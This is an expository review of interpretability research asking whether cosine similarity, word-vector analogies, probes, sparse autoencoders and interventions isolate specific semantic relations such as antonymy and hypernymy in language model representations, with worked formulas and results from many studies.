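# Do interpretability methods isolate a single relation in a neural network's representations?

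## What would it mean to isolate one relation?

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, converts each word it receives into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the word's representation. Networks that process images represent pictures in much the same way. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar representations, so the vectors form a kind of map on which related words lie close together. Researchers have relied on such maps for years in interpretability research, which tries to find out what trained networks compute internally. But two words can be related in many ways, and the distance between them is a single number that doesn't show which relations they have.

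The neighbours of "hot" are likely to include "warm", which has a similar but less intense meaning, "cold", which means the opposite, and "stove", an object that gets hot. Opposites are close together because people use them in the same contexts, since soup, weather and water can all be hot or cold. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, give the example of "happy" and "sad", which both appear beside "person", "feeling" and "day". Isolating a relation means finding something in the representations (a direction, a region, a single unit or a rule) that corresponds to that relation and not to others.

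The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A word's nearest neighbour is the other word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own.

In a modern language model, a word has many representations. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each token's vector, and the result is called the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The hidden state for "hot" differs between "hot soup" and "hot topic", whereas an older system such as fastText gives the word the same vector of 300 numbers everywhere. Experimenters therefore have to choose which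 layer and token to use. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) mainly use the final layer and average over the pieces of a split word. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) use an intermediate layer and the last token of a name. Nearly all the experiments use open models with at most about 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so their results may not carry over to larger systems.

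### Similar words and similar pairs

Cosine similarity compares two words, but a relation such as "opposite of" belongs to a pair of words, so it is natural to compare one pair with another. Turney (2006), in *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, distinguishes attributional similarity, the degree to which the properties of two words correspond, from relational similarity, the degree to which the relations within two pairs correspond. Dogs and wolves have a good deal of attributional similarity, and Turney treats synonymy as a high degree of it. The pairs dog:bark and cat:meow have relational similarity.

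By these definitions, "hot" and "cold" are attributionally similar because both are kinds of temperature. "Bee" and "honey" are too, because hives contain both. Attributional similarity therefore includes opposites, associates and look-alikes, the same mixture found around "hot".

Relational similarity, the likeness between pairs of words, does not always follow from attributional similarity, the likeness between single words. In the analogy mason:stone::carpenter:wood (a mason is to stone as a carpenter is to wood), a mason resembles a carpenter and stone resembles wood, so a procedure that compares only single words could pick the right answer without registering the relation. That does not work for traffic:street::water:riverbed. Traffic flows over a street as water flows over a riverbed, but traffic is not much like water. Turney calls the mason case a near analogy and the traffic case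 a far one. In his tests on exam questions, comparing single words did better than guessing but worse than comparing pairs.

### Three things called a relation

Interpretability papers use the word "relation" for at least three different objects.

A pair relation is a label that applies to two words together. Most labels come from WordNet, a large hand-built database of English that groups words by meaning and records the links between the groups. Diera and Scherp use four of them: synonym (happy, joyful), antonym (happy, sad), hypernym, or broader term (dog, animal), and hyponym, or narrower term (dog, beagle). Cao and colleagues add meronym and holonym, for parts and wholes. These labels have logical properties that an experiment can check. Synonymy and antonymy are symmetric, so the order of the words makes no difference. Hypernymy is asymmetric, and swapping the words turns it into hyponymy.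 It is also transitive, so if "bird" is broader than "robin" and "animal" is broader than "bird", then "animal" is broader than "robin". In experiments on pair relations, researchers supply both words and ask which label applies.

A relation map is a rule that takes only a subject as input and returns an object. Hernandez and colleagues write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet), and look for a function of the form R(s) = Ws + b, where s is the subject's hidden state, W is a matrix and b is a vector. The output should approximate the late hidden state from which the model would produce the word "trumpet". The same W and b must work for every musician, so for the tuba player Carol Jantsch, the output should approximate the state that produces "tuba".

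An attribute is one fact about one entity. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for comparing interpretability methods, lists six attributes for cities: country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone and continent. The model's representation of Paris presumably carries all six, since the model can answer questions about each. The researchers want to know whether one part of that representation holds the continent and another part holds the language.

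The same fact can fit under all three headings. "Paris is in Europe" can be treated as a label on the pair (Paris, Europe), an instance of the map from cities to continents, or an attribute of Paris. Turney repeats a remark by the psychologist Dedre Gentner that even "large" can be a property of one thing or a comparison between two. Which heading applies depends on what the researchers supply as input in the experiment and what they ask for as output.

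For the same reason, success with one kind of relation does not carry over to another. A map that takes "France" to "Paris" never has to judge whether two words are a country and its capital, and a classifier that labels (hot, cold) as antonyms need not be able to produce "cold" from "hot". Two recent studies show how easily these kinds are confused. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) fits linear maps to dozens of relations and applies each map to the subjects of all the others. It concludes that the maps extract coarse properties, such as the country associated with a capital city or a dish, which is closer to reading an attribute than to computing a particular relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) asks why some relations fit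 a linear map much better than others. It computes a score from the subject's representation, with no information about the relation. Across 28 relations in the open model OLMo-3-7B, this score correlated at about 0.74 with how often the fitted map reproduced the model's own answer. A good relation map may therefore owe much of its success to what the subject's vector already contains.

### The methods and their formulas

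A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself alone. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) gives the standard form:

softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row per label, so for a hidden state h, Wh + b gives one score per label. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to make the probabilities fit the known labels as well as possible. If accuracy is also high on examples not used in training, then flat boundaries in the space of hidden states separate the labels, and researchers call the information linearly decodable.

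A probe for a pair relation needs two words as input, and researchers can combine them by joining their vectors end to end or subtracting one from the other. Diera and Scherp put both words into a short neutral sentence and average the hidden states of its tokens. Cao and colleagues use a bilinear score, aᵀWᵣc, where a and c are the representations of the two words and each relation r has its own matrix Wᵣ.

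The score multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and weights each product by an entry of Wᵣ. Unless Wᵣ is symmetric, swapping the two words changes the score, so this kind of probe can detect the relation's direction.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few active units out of many thousands. For a hidden state x it computes

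f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The first step is the encoder. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves a long list f of unit activations, most of them zero. The second step, the decoder, adds up one fixed direction (a column of W₂) for each active unit and so produces x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖f‖₁

in which the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also describe a common variant that drops the second term and simply keeps the K largest activations. Each unit, together with the direction it adds, is a sparse feature.

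Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model and studied 4,096 of the resulting features in detail. The method doesn't name the features, so researchers usually name one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Bricken and colleagues also require that the feature's effects on later computation make sense and agree with the reading that its activating texts suggest. A feature for antonymy would have to be active on opposites in general, not just on words about temperature.

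Feature attribution starts from an output. It takes a score, such as the one a model gives to "cold" after the words "the opposite of hot is", and divides it among the input words or among units inside the network. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the actual input x with a neutral baseline x′, for text often a vector of zeros. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x and tracks how sensitive the score F is to each part along the way:

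attribution of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which extends the method to neurons inside the network, interprets completeness as a full accounting of the change in the score. But relations are joint effects, and the method has to divide joint effects among individual inputs. For example, if F is x₁ × x₂ and the baseline is zero, each input gets half the product, although neither has any effect when the other is zero.

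An intervention changes the model's internal state to test how the output changes. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes a unit or direction, usually by setting it to zero. An interchange intervention replaces part of the state with the value the model computes for that part on another input. Huang and colleagues run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the continent. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of", overwrite the same part with the recorded value, and check whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". Using a value from a real input keeps that part of the state within the range the model produces.

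### Four tests of isolation

Papers on relations often fail to distinguish three claims: that a relation can be read out of a representation, that the readout is specific to that relation, and that the model uses what the method found. Four tests can separate these claims. These tests overlap with the requirements Huang and colleagues set for RAVEL, namely that a method be faithful to the model, causal, general and able to isolate single concepts. Pair relations add a requirement about direction.

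A method that isolates one relation should first be able to distinguish it from similar relations. If it separates antonyms from random pairs like (dog, table), it may only have detected that antonyms are related somehow, so it should also separate them from synonyms. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe of Cao and colleagues recognised unrelated pairs much better than real relations, scoring 0.46 on unrelated pairs and no more than 0.27 on any of the six relations. (The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, minus what the same probe achieves on random vectors.) Some of the gap may come from the data, which contained almost 500,000 distinct unrelated word pairs and fewer than 13,000 for any one relation. Even so, a result against random pairs is weak evidence of specificity. Diera and Scherp use the stricter comparison in one of their measures. They take the probe's score for the correct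 relation and subtract the highest score among the other relations, excluding the random class.

A method should also distinguish a relation from its reverse, such as going from "dog" to the broader term "animal" and going from "animal" to "dog". Cosine similarity can't make this distinction because cos(u, v) equals cos(v, u). Swapping the words tests whether a method can. Cao and colleagues count a hypernym pair as correct only if the probe answers "hypernym" in one order and "hyponym" in the other, while for synonyms and antonyms the answer must stay the same. They also never include both orders of a pair in the data, since a probe could otherwise learn the reversal from examples. For relation maps, the map from countries to capitals and the map from capitals to countries have to be found separately.

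The method also has to work on words it wasn't fitted to. A probe trained on fifty pairs with "animal" as the broader term can label a fifty-first without using any information about the other word. Cao and colleagues describe an early study of hypernymy in the model BERT, by Ravichander and colleagues in 2020. Probe accuracy exceeded 0.90 when only the broader term was new but fell below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new. Cao and colleagues and Diera and Scherp therefore split their data by lemma, the dictionary form of a word, so if "leg" is in the training set, neither "leg" nor "legs" may appear in the test set. Hernandez and colleagues apply their maps to new subjects. RAVEL has two versions of the test, one with new entities and one with new wordings of the question.

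The last test is selective change. If a method has found what the model uses for a relation, altering it should change the model's output for that relation and leave its output for other relations unchanged. Huang and colleagues measure both. After the swap from Tokyo, the model should output Asia as the continent of Paris and still output French as its language. If it outputs "Japanese", the swap has changed more than the continent. For antonymy, the equivalent would be an ablation that impairs the model's completion of "the opposite of hot is" but not of "a beagle is a kind of".

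It matters where researchers measure the effect of an intervention. Diera and Scherp alter sparse features and measure the effect on their probe's output, and they say they make no claim about the words the model goes on to predict. This effect shows that the probe depends on those features, but not whether the model does.

Failures on these tests need careful interpretation too. Hernandez and colleagues evaluate only facts that the model gets right, yet for some relations, such as a company and its CEO, the linear map still does poorly. The model evidently retrieves these facts in a way that one linear map does not capture. Huang and colleagues also allow that a model may store two attributes in a way that no method could fully separate.

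## What does nearest-neighbour similarity show about a relation?

A list of nearest neighbours is the simplest evidence to collect about what a network has learned, since it requires no labels or extra training, but it is easy to over-interpret. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show a relation's direction. It also can't show which relation holds, because it is a single number.

A small example with invented vectors makes the second limit concrete:

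hot = (3, 1, 0), cold = (3, −1, 0), boat = (0, 0, 3)

Suppose the first coordinate measures how much a word has to do with temperature, the second runs from cold to hot, and the third measures how much a word has to do with travel by water. Let hot = (3, 1, 0) and cold = (3, −1, 0). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and both have length √10, so their cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. The cosine of "hot" and "boat" is 0. A fourth word, scalding = (1.8, 2.6, 0), also has length √10, and its dot product with "hot" is 5.4 + 2.6 = 8. Its cosine with "hot" is therefore also 0.8, so "hot" is as similar to its opposite as to a stronger word for the same thing.

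The second coordinate is positive for "hot" and "scalding" and negative for "cold", so it separates "cold" from the other two. Cosine similarity combines this coordinate with the others, which hides the difference. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence for any particular relation. Vectors may also encode a difference between two relations even when cosine doesn't separate them.

Nearest-neighbour lists can seem directional even though cosine similarity is symmetric. "Cold" might be the nearest neighbour of "hot" while the nearest neighbour of "cold" is "chilly". This asymmetry comes from how crowded the space is around each word, and is not evidence of how the two words are related.

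### Why opposites end up close together

Opposites occur among the same words, and systems such as word2vec and GloVe learn a word's vector from the words around it. In the most common version of word2vec, a small network is given a word and learns to predict the words within a few positions of it. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". The network has to predict the same three neighbours from "hot" as from "cold", so training pushes the two vectors closer together.

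A word's nearest neighbours can be related to it in different ways. According to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019), the words closest to "small" in GloVe include the synonyms "tiny" and "little", the antonyms "large" and "big", and also "very" and "some". *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) adds pairs like "cat" and "dog", which fall under the same broader term, and cites later studies that found the same mixing in the vectors of transformers, the network design behind current language models.

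Real vectors, like the invented ones, also seem to hold information that plain cosine doesn't bring out. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reports that word2vec, GloVe and especially fastText vectors hold information that separates antonyms from synonyms to some extent. One remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the finished vectors so that known antonyms lie further apart and known synonyms closer together. Cosine then separates the two better, but only because someone supplied a list of both beforehand.

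### Subtracting one word from another

The best-known attempt to get relations out of word vectors uses differences between them. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues popularised it in 2013 with the example king − man + woman ≈ queen. The method solves analogies of the form a is to a′ as b is to what? Take debug:debugging::scream:?, where the answer should be "screaming". The procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract the vector for "debug" from the vector for "debugging". The result, a′ − a, is the offset.
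2. Add the offset to the vector for "scream". This gives a point in the space that almost certainly doesn't coincide with any word.
3. Return the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that point.

If this works for many verbs, the relation between a verb and its "-ing" form seems to correspond to one direction in the space. Unlike cosine similarity, an offset also depends on the order of the pair, since a′ − a and a − a′ point in opposite directions. Researchers have since looked for similar offsets between sparse features.

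The third step still relies on nearest neighbours. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that this could produce right answers for the wrong reason. If "debug" and "debugging" are very similar, the offset between them is short, so the method starts at "scream" and barely moves. The closest other word may well be "screaming", whatever the offset's direction. To find out how often this happens, Linzen compared the method with simpler procedures that use the first pair wrongly or not at all.

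| Method | Returns the word closest to | Use of the first pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offset method | b + (a′ − a) | the offset |
| ONLY-B | b | none |
| IGNORE-A | b + a′ | a′ only |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a′ − a) | the offset, backwards |

He ran them on Mikolov's test set, which has 14 categories of analogy, from capitals and currencies to plurals and superlatives. The vectors came from word2vec, trained on web text and Wikipedia. For plurals, ONLY-B was right 70% of the time. It returned the nearest neighbour of the singular, which was usually the plural, as with "banana" and "bananas". Even ADD-OPPOSITE, which moves in the wrong direction, was right 45% of the time. Good results on plurals therefore show mainly that singulars and plurals are close together.

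Researchers normally prevent the method from returning any of the three words in the question (a, a′ and b). When Linzen lifted this rule, the closest word was b itself in 93% of cases and a′ in another 5%. So the offset rarely moves the starting point far enough for the right answer to become the closest word. Linzen admits that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the three given words, but some of the method's success still comes from the rule and isn't evidence about the shape of the space.

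He also reversed the questions. The offset from a country to its capital is the offset from the capital to the country with the sign changed, so a method that measured only how consistent the offsets are should be equally accurate in both directions. Accuracy on common capitals was 90% from capital to country but 53% from country to capital. For US cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, though part of that drop is expected because a state has many cities, whose offsets to the state are unlikely to match. Across the categories, changes in the offset method's accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with changes in ONLY-B's, which suggests that the crowding of words around each answer strongly affects the results.

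The offset method still beat all of these baselines. In the vectors that did best overall, it solved 60% of the analogies, 36 percentage points more than ONLY-B and 29 more than IGNORE-A. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as bad:worst, so success there is much better evidence of a consistent offset. Linzen's results undermine the use of raw accuracy as a measure of how well a space encodes a relation.

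### How much does the offset contribute?

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out where the score comes from. Write o for the offset of the first pair, a′ − a, and p for the offset of the second, b′ − b. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the method scores the right answer b′ by the dot product (b + o)·b′. Since b′ equals b + p, this expands to

b·b′ + o·p + o·b

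The first term measures how similar the two words of the second pair are, such as "France" and "Paris". The second measures how similar the two offsets are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third does not depend on the answer.

Fournier and colleagues computed the average of each term for forty relations in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The first term was large, and the second was positive for every relation but almost always smaller. For vectors of length 1, the algebra also shows that b is closer than b′ whenever o·p is less than 1 − cos(b, b′), the cosine distance between b and b′. In practice it was less, which accounts for Linzen's 93%. This happens because the offsets don't point in similar enough directions. They are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so Linzen's suspicion about short offsets was wrong.

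Even offsets that point the same way may not encode the relation. If all countries lay in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every line from a country to a capital would run in roughly the same direction, including the line from France to Beijing. The vectors would distinguish countries from capitals without recording which capital belongs to which country.

To separate these two situations, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the pairs within each relation and asked whether the true offsets were more parallel than the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets, picked at random, are more alike than two shuffled ones. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The test set has four groups of relations:

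| Group | Example | Mean similarity of true offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | singular to plural | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | adding a prefix or suffix | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | country to capital | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning | synonyms, antonyms | 0.031 | 0.539 |

For world knowledge, shuffling the pairings lowered the mean similarity of the offsets only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of the parallelism came from the regions that the two kinds of word occupy rather than from the correct pairing. Fournier and colleagues conclude that word vectors encode regularities but that the standard test measures them badly. Their results support this for grammar. The evidence is weak for synonyms, antonyms and similar relations, where none of the six sets of vectors they compared scored above 0.552.

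Some of that weakness comes from the method itself. Antonymy is symmetric, but an offset has a direction. In the invented example, the offset from "hot" to "cold" is (0, −2, 0), and adding it to "cold" gives (3, −3, 0), which is further from "hot" than "cold" is. Unless someone lists every pair in a matching order, say with the "more" word first, the offsets of different antonym pairs will tend to cancel. A low score for antonyms shows that they share no single offset, but the vectors may still encode opposition in some other way.

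### Nearest neighbours among pairs

Nearest neighbours can track relations if each vector represents a pair of words. In *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*, Turney and Littman (2005) used a web search engine to count the pages containing various phrases that join the two words in a pair, such as mason:stone. These counts became the pair's vector, so two pairs have a high cosine if similar phrases connect their words. The symmetry of cosine isn't a problem here, because the resemblance between mason:stone and carpenter:wood is also symmetric, and the counts already reflect the order of the words within each pair.

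Turney refined this into latent relational analysis, which finds the joining phrases automatically, compresses the table of counts with singular value decomposition, and adds synonym variants of each pair, such as traffic:road alongside traffic:street.

The earlier method and latent relational analysis were both tested on 600 noun phrases, which people had sorted into 30 classes of relation. For example, "laser printer" belongs to the class "instrument", because the printer uses the laser as an instrument. Each method assigned a test phrase the class of its nearest neighbour among the labelled phrases. The earlier method classified 27.8% of the phrases correctly, and latent relational analysis classified 39.8% correctly. Putting every phrase in the largest class would get 8.2% right.

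The exam questions mentioned earlier allow a direct comparison between methods that measure the similarity of single words and methods that compare word pairs. Each of the 374 questions has five options, so guessing gets 20%. The best single-word measure scored 35%, while Turney and Littman's pair vectors scored 47% and latent relational analysis scored 56%, about the same as the average college applicant.

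So the limits at the start of this section apply to cosine between words, and a different choice of vectors can avoid them. But at 39.8% accuracy, the method still put most of the phrases in the wrong class. The vectors are also counts of phrases in text, assembled by a method designed to capture relations, so the result doesn't show that a language model's hidden states contain anything similar.

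### Telling the model what to compare

A newer approach keeps ordinary cosine similarity but changes the vectors to suit the question. It uses embedding models, which are networks trained to turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector for search and comparison. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) credits InstructOR (2023) with the idea of putting an instruction in front of the text. In the invented example, a good instruction would stretch the second coordinate and shrink the others. But each new instruction can require encoding the whole collection again.

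*CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested whether embedding models can measure how similar two sentences are under a stated condition. Each sentence pair had two conditions. In one pair, a woman in an orange dress is about to serve at tennis, and a girl in a grey uniform is playing tennis. Their similarity should be rated 1 out of 5 for "color of the dress" and 5 out of 5 for "name of the game". A model called NV-Embed-v2 gave them a cosine of 0.48 under the first condition and 0.62 under the second, which is the right order but a small difference. Over the whole test set, the rank correlation between its cosines and the ratings was 38, where 100 is perfect, and five other models did worse.

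Zhang and colleagues then trained a small extra layer on rated examples without changing the embedding model. The correlation rose to 75, and the two tennis cosines moved to 0.25 and 0.97. A purely linear layer did nearly as well, at 74. It seems the vectors already contained most of the relevant information but cosine gave it too little weight, as with "hot" and "cold". Fine-tuning a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, reached 80.

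Without such training, general similarity is hard to remove. *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that asks an ordinary language model to express a text in one word "in terms of" some condition and uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt as the embedding. *Focusing Condition* (Cheng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared these embeddings with unconditioned ones. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, their average cosine was 0.763, so adding the condition had changed the vector only moderately. Subtracting the general part inside the network raised the average score over seven datasets modestly, from 42.3 to 45.6, with settings tuned separately on each dataset.

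In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues at the University of Turku (2026) tested a relation directly against similarity. They gave eight embedding models an instruction to find, for example, the answer to a question. They attached the instruction only to the question, so the comparison was no longer symmetric. They then added a paraphrase of each question to the candidates. The paraphrase is more similar to the question than the answer is, but it doesn't answer the question.

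On a well-known set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right passage first 72.4% of the time. Adding paraphrases of the questions to the pool lowered this to 1.4%, though the right passage was still in the top five 77.8% of the time, usually below the paraphrase. Adding unrelated questions instead lowered it only to 68.5%, so the larger pool accounted for little of the drop. On translation, two of the eight models stayed above 95% with their best language and instruction, while the other six fell to 67% or less. In normal tests without paraphrases, instructions unrelated to the task often did about as well as relevant ones, and for one model a string of random keystrokes was among the best. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) raises the related concern that published scores for these models usually rest on a single wording of the instruction.

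Training partly explains the failure. Myntti and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model with paraphrases as examples of wrong answers. Its score with paraphrases in the pool rose from 1.4% to 47.0%, while its score on the normal test changed little. Fine-tuning on the same data without the paraphrases brought no such improvement. A model can therefore learn to prioritise a relation over similarity, but standard training does little to teach this because its examples of wrong answers are rarely near-copies of the question.

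Choosing between two aspects of one text is easier. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) uses customer messages that can be grouped by what the customer feels or by what the customer needs, depending on the question. An embedding that doesn't respond to the question scores 100 on their test, and one that always responds correctly scores 200. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 190 with instructions. The paper also introduces a method for embedding models that take no instructions. A language model processes the text together with the question, and the weight it places on each word sets how much that word counts in the embedding. With this method, the scores of five such embedding models rose from 100 to between 125 and 158.

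Their method can only re-weight what the embedding model has already computed, and they note that it cannot add "how two entities relate". It improved the grouping of sentences by the relation between two marked entities by only 1 to 4 points, compared with 15 to 27 points for grouping news articles by country. A linear probe could already read the country from the original embeddings with 94 to 96% accuracy, and re-weighting changed that figure by less than a point. The original vectors therefore contained the country even though cosine similarity did not reveal it.

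## Does a probe detect the relation or something that goes with it?

A probe can recover information that cosine similarity obscures, as it did with the countries in the news articles. But a probe learns to use whatever helps predict the labels, so one trained to detect a relation may instead detect something that tends to accompany it.

To build a probe for hypernymy, researchers collect pairs in which the second word is the broader term, such as (dog, animal), and pairs in which it isn't, such as (dog, table). They train the probe on the combined vectors of each pair and measure its accuracy on pairs they held back. High accuracy shows that something in the vectors differs between the two kinds of pair. The difference could be hypernymy, but it could also be similarity, since "dog" is more similar to "animal" than to "table", or a property of the second word alone, since "animal" is a more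 typical broader term than "table" whatever word comes first.

### What a linear probe can compute from two words

The simplest way to combine two vectors x and y is to join them end to end. A linear probe on the joined vector computes

s(x, y) = u·x + v·y

and accepts the pair if the score is above some threshold. The vectors u and v hold the weights that the probe learns. One part of the score depends only on the first word and the other only on the second, so

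s(dog, animal) + s(banana, fruit) = s(dog, fruit) + s(banana, animal)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If both scores on the left are above the threshold, at least one score on the right must be above it too. So the probe can't accept the two correct pairs and reject both of the wrong ones, however good the vectors are and however long the training lasts.

Suppose a probe scores a pair by adding a contribution from each word: 1 for "dog", 2 for "banana", 4 for "animal" and 3 for "fruit". The correct pairs, (dog, animal) and (banana, fruit), both score 5, while (dog, fruit) scores 4 and (banana, animal) scores 6. Any threshold low enough for the correct pairs to pass is also low enough for (banana, animal), because that pair has the highest score.

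The term v·y ranks all possible second words in the same order, whatever the first word is. The probe can therefore learn that "animal" is a typical broader term and "dog" a typical narrower one, but not that the two belong together. Subtracting the vectors doesn't help, since v·(y − x) equals v·y − v·x. Such a probe can still be very accurate if the test contains few pairs like (banana, animal), which are rare among random negative pairs.

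The argument doesn't apply to probes that let the two words interact. With the bilinear score xᵀWy, the two sides of the equation differ by (dog − banana)ᵀW(animal − fruit), which is usually not zero. A hidden layer also allows interaction. The probe in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) has a hidden layer of 300 units, and the probe's input includes the elementwise product of the two vectors. The argument also fails if the model has read both words together, as in the short sentences that Diera and Scherp use. A transformer's layers pass information between tokens, so the hidden state for "animal" may already depend on whether "dog" or "banana" came before it. A linear probe can then detect a combination that the model computed.

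Squaring has a similar effect. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, look for a matrix that maps the joined vector of every related pair close to zero while the result for every unrelated pair keeps a squared length of at least 1. If A and B are the halves of the matrix that act on the two words, the squared length is

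‖Ax + By‖² = ‖Ax‖² + ‖By‖² + 2(Ax)·(By)

and the last term depends on both words. Their unrelated pairs are mismatched combinations of the same words, like (dog, fruit). They report an error of zero for inflection and word formation in all three models they tested, and average errors between 0.81 and 0.92 for relations of word meaning.

The matrix is fitted and scored on the same pairs, which weakens the zeros as evidence. Two joined GloVe vectors have 600 numbers, while the average word-formation relation has about 125 related pairs. With fewer pairs than dimensions, some directions always give exactly zero for every related pair, and for one-to-one relations random vectors would usually pass as well. The larger errors partly reflect how many partners each word has. For example, the joined vector for (Britain, Hindi) equals (India, Hindi) plus (Britain, English) minus (India, English). If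 those last three pairs all count as related, a matrix that maps them to zero must also map (Britain, Hindi) to zero, whatever the model's vectors are.

### Lexical memorisation

The best-known evidence that probes detect something that goes with a relation instead of the relation itself comes from *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015), by Omer Levy and colleagues. According to *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016), they tested joined and subtracted word vectors on five datasets, two with only hypernyms and three with a wider range of relations. Both methods failed. Levy and colleagues showed mathematically that the methods were learning how typical the second word was as a broader term, which became known as lexical memorisation. Models trained on *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset for judging how far one thing is a type of another, gave high scores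 even to (plant, animal).

In *Fine-tuning language models to recognize semantic relations*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2023) tested whether newer models avoid the problem. They gave both words at once to BERT and T5, pretrained language models with 110 and 220 million parameters, and fine-tuned them, changing the models' own weights. A fine-tuned model isn't strictly a probe, but it should have been at least as capable as one of learning the relation.

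To measure memorisation, they split four standard datasets so that no word appeared in both training and test pairs. This left only about a third of the training data, so they also trained on sets of the same size that could share words with the test pairs. The table gives BERT's F1 scores, along with those of human graders on a sample of 100 pairs from each dataset.

| Dataset | All training data | Less data, words shared | Less data, no words shared | People |
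|---|---|---|---|---|
| K&H+N | 0.987 | 0.933 | 0.733 | 0.98 |
| BLESS | 0.942 | 0.889 | 0.855 | 0.96 |
| ROOT09 | 0.921 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.95 |
| EVALution | 0.701 | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.82 |

BERT had seemed to perform as well as people on K&H+N, which covers broader terms, parts and words of the same kind. At equal training size, separating the words lowered BERT's score by 0.20 and T5's by 0.24, so memorisation accounted for much of the apparent success. Roussinov and colleagues conclude that separation lowers scores by more than the loss of training data does, but for BERT this holds only on K&H+N and ROOT09. On EVALution, nearly all of BERT's drop came from having less data.

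EVALution is hard for a different reason. It includes synonyms and antonyms alongside broader terms, parts and materials, so a model has to distinguish between relations that all link similar words. With shared words and the full training set, BERT scored 0.74 on antonyms but only 0.43 on synonyms. It often confused synonyms with antonyms and broader terms, and preventing memorisation would do little to reduce that confusion.

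### Harder test pairs

Using different words in the training and test sets, usually called a lexical split, has become standard. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) extends the split to the validation set, which researchers use to choose a classifier's settings. If the validation set shares words with the training set, settings that favour memorisation will look best.

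Even a strict split doesn't rule out a more general version of the same shortcut. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) points out that "device" in the training data and "appliance" in the test data have similar vectors, and both are typical broader terms. A classifier can learn where such words lie in the vector space and use that to classify words that weren't in its training data.

Roussinov and colleagues found something similar in an informal test of BERT. They fine-tuned the model on a dataset with separated words, where it scored 0.832 against 0.90 for people. Then they invented 100 names such as "car air" and "circle air", and the model classified every one as an airline. It also classified all 30 real airlines they tried as airports, and 62% of them as record labels. Most of the true pairs in the dataset involved names, and most of the false ones joined unrelated topics, such as "oregon"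 and "piano". The model could therefore score well by checking whether the first word looked like a name and roughly fitted the topic.

Better negative pairs can block particular shortcuts. Suppose the data include mismatched pairs such as (dog, fruit) and (banana, animal), and each word is equally common in true and false pairs. A probe then can't identify true pairs by detecting that "animal" is a typical broader term, and a linear probe on joined vectors has no useful signal. But a probe that measures similarity can still succeed, because "dog" is more similar to "animal" than to "fruit".

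Testing a probe on reversed pairs rules out the possibility that it detects only similarity, which is the same in both directions. The probe could still pass by comparing how general the two words are. If g is a direction that measures generality, the score g·(y − x) is positive for (dog, animal) and negative for (animal, dog), so even a simple additive probe can pass the reversal test without any information about which words are related.

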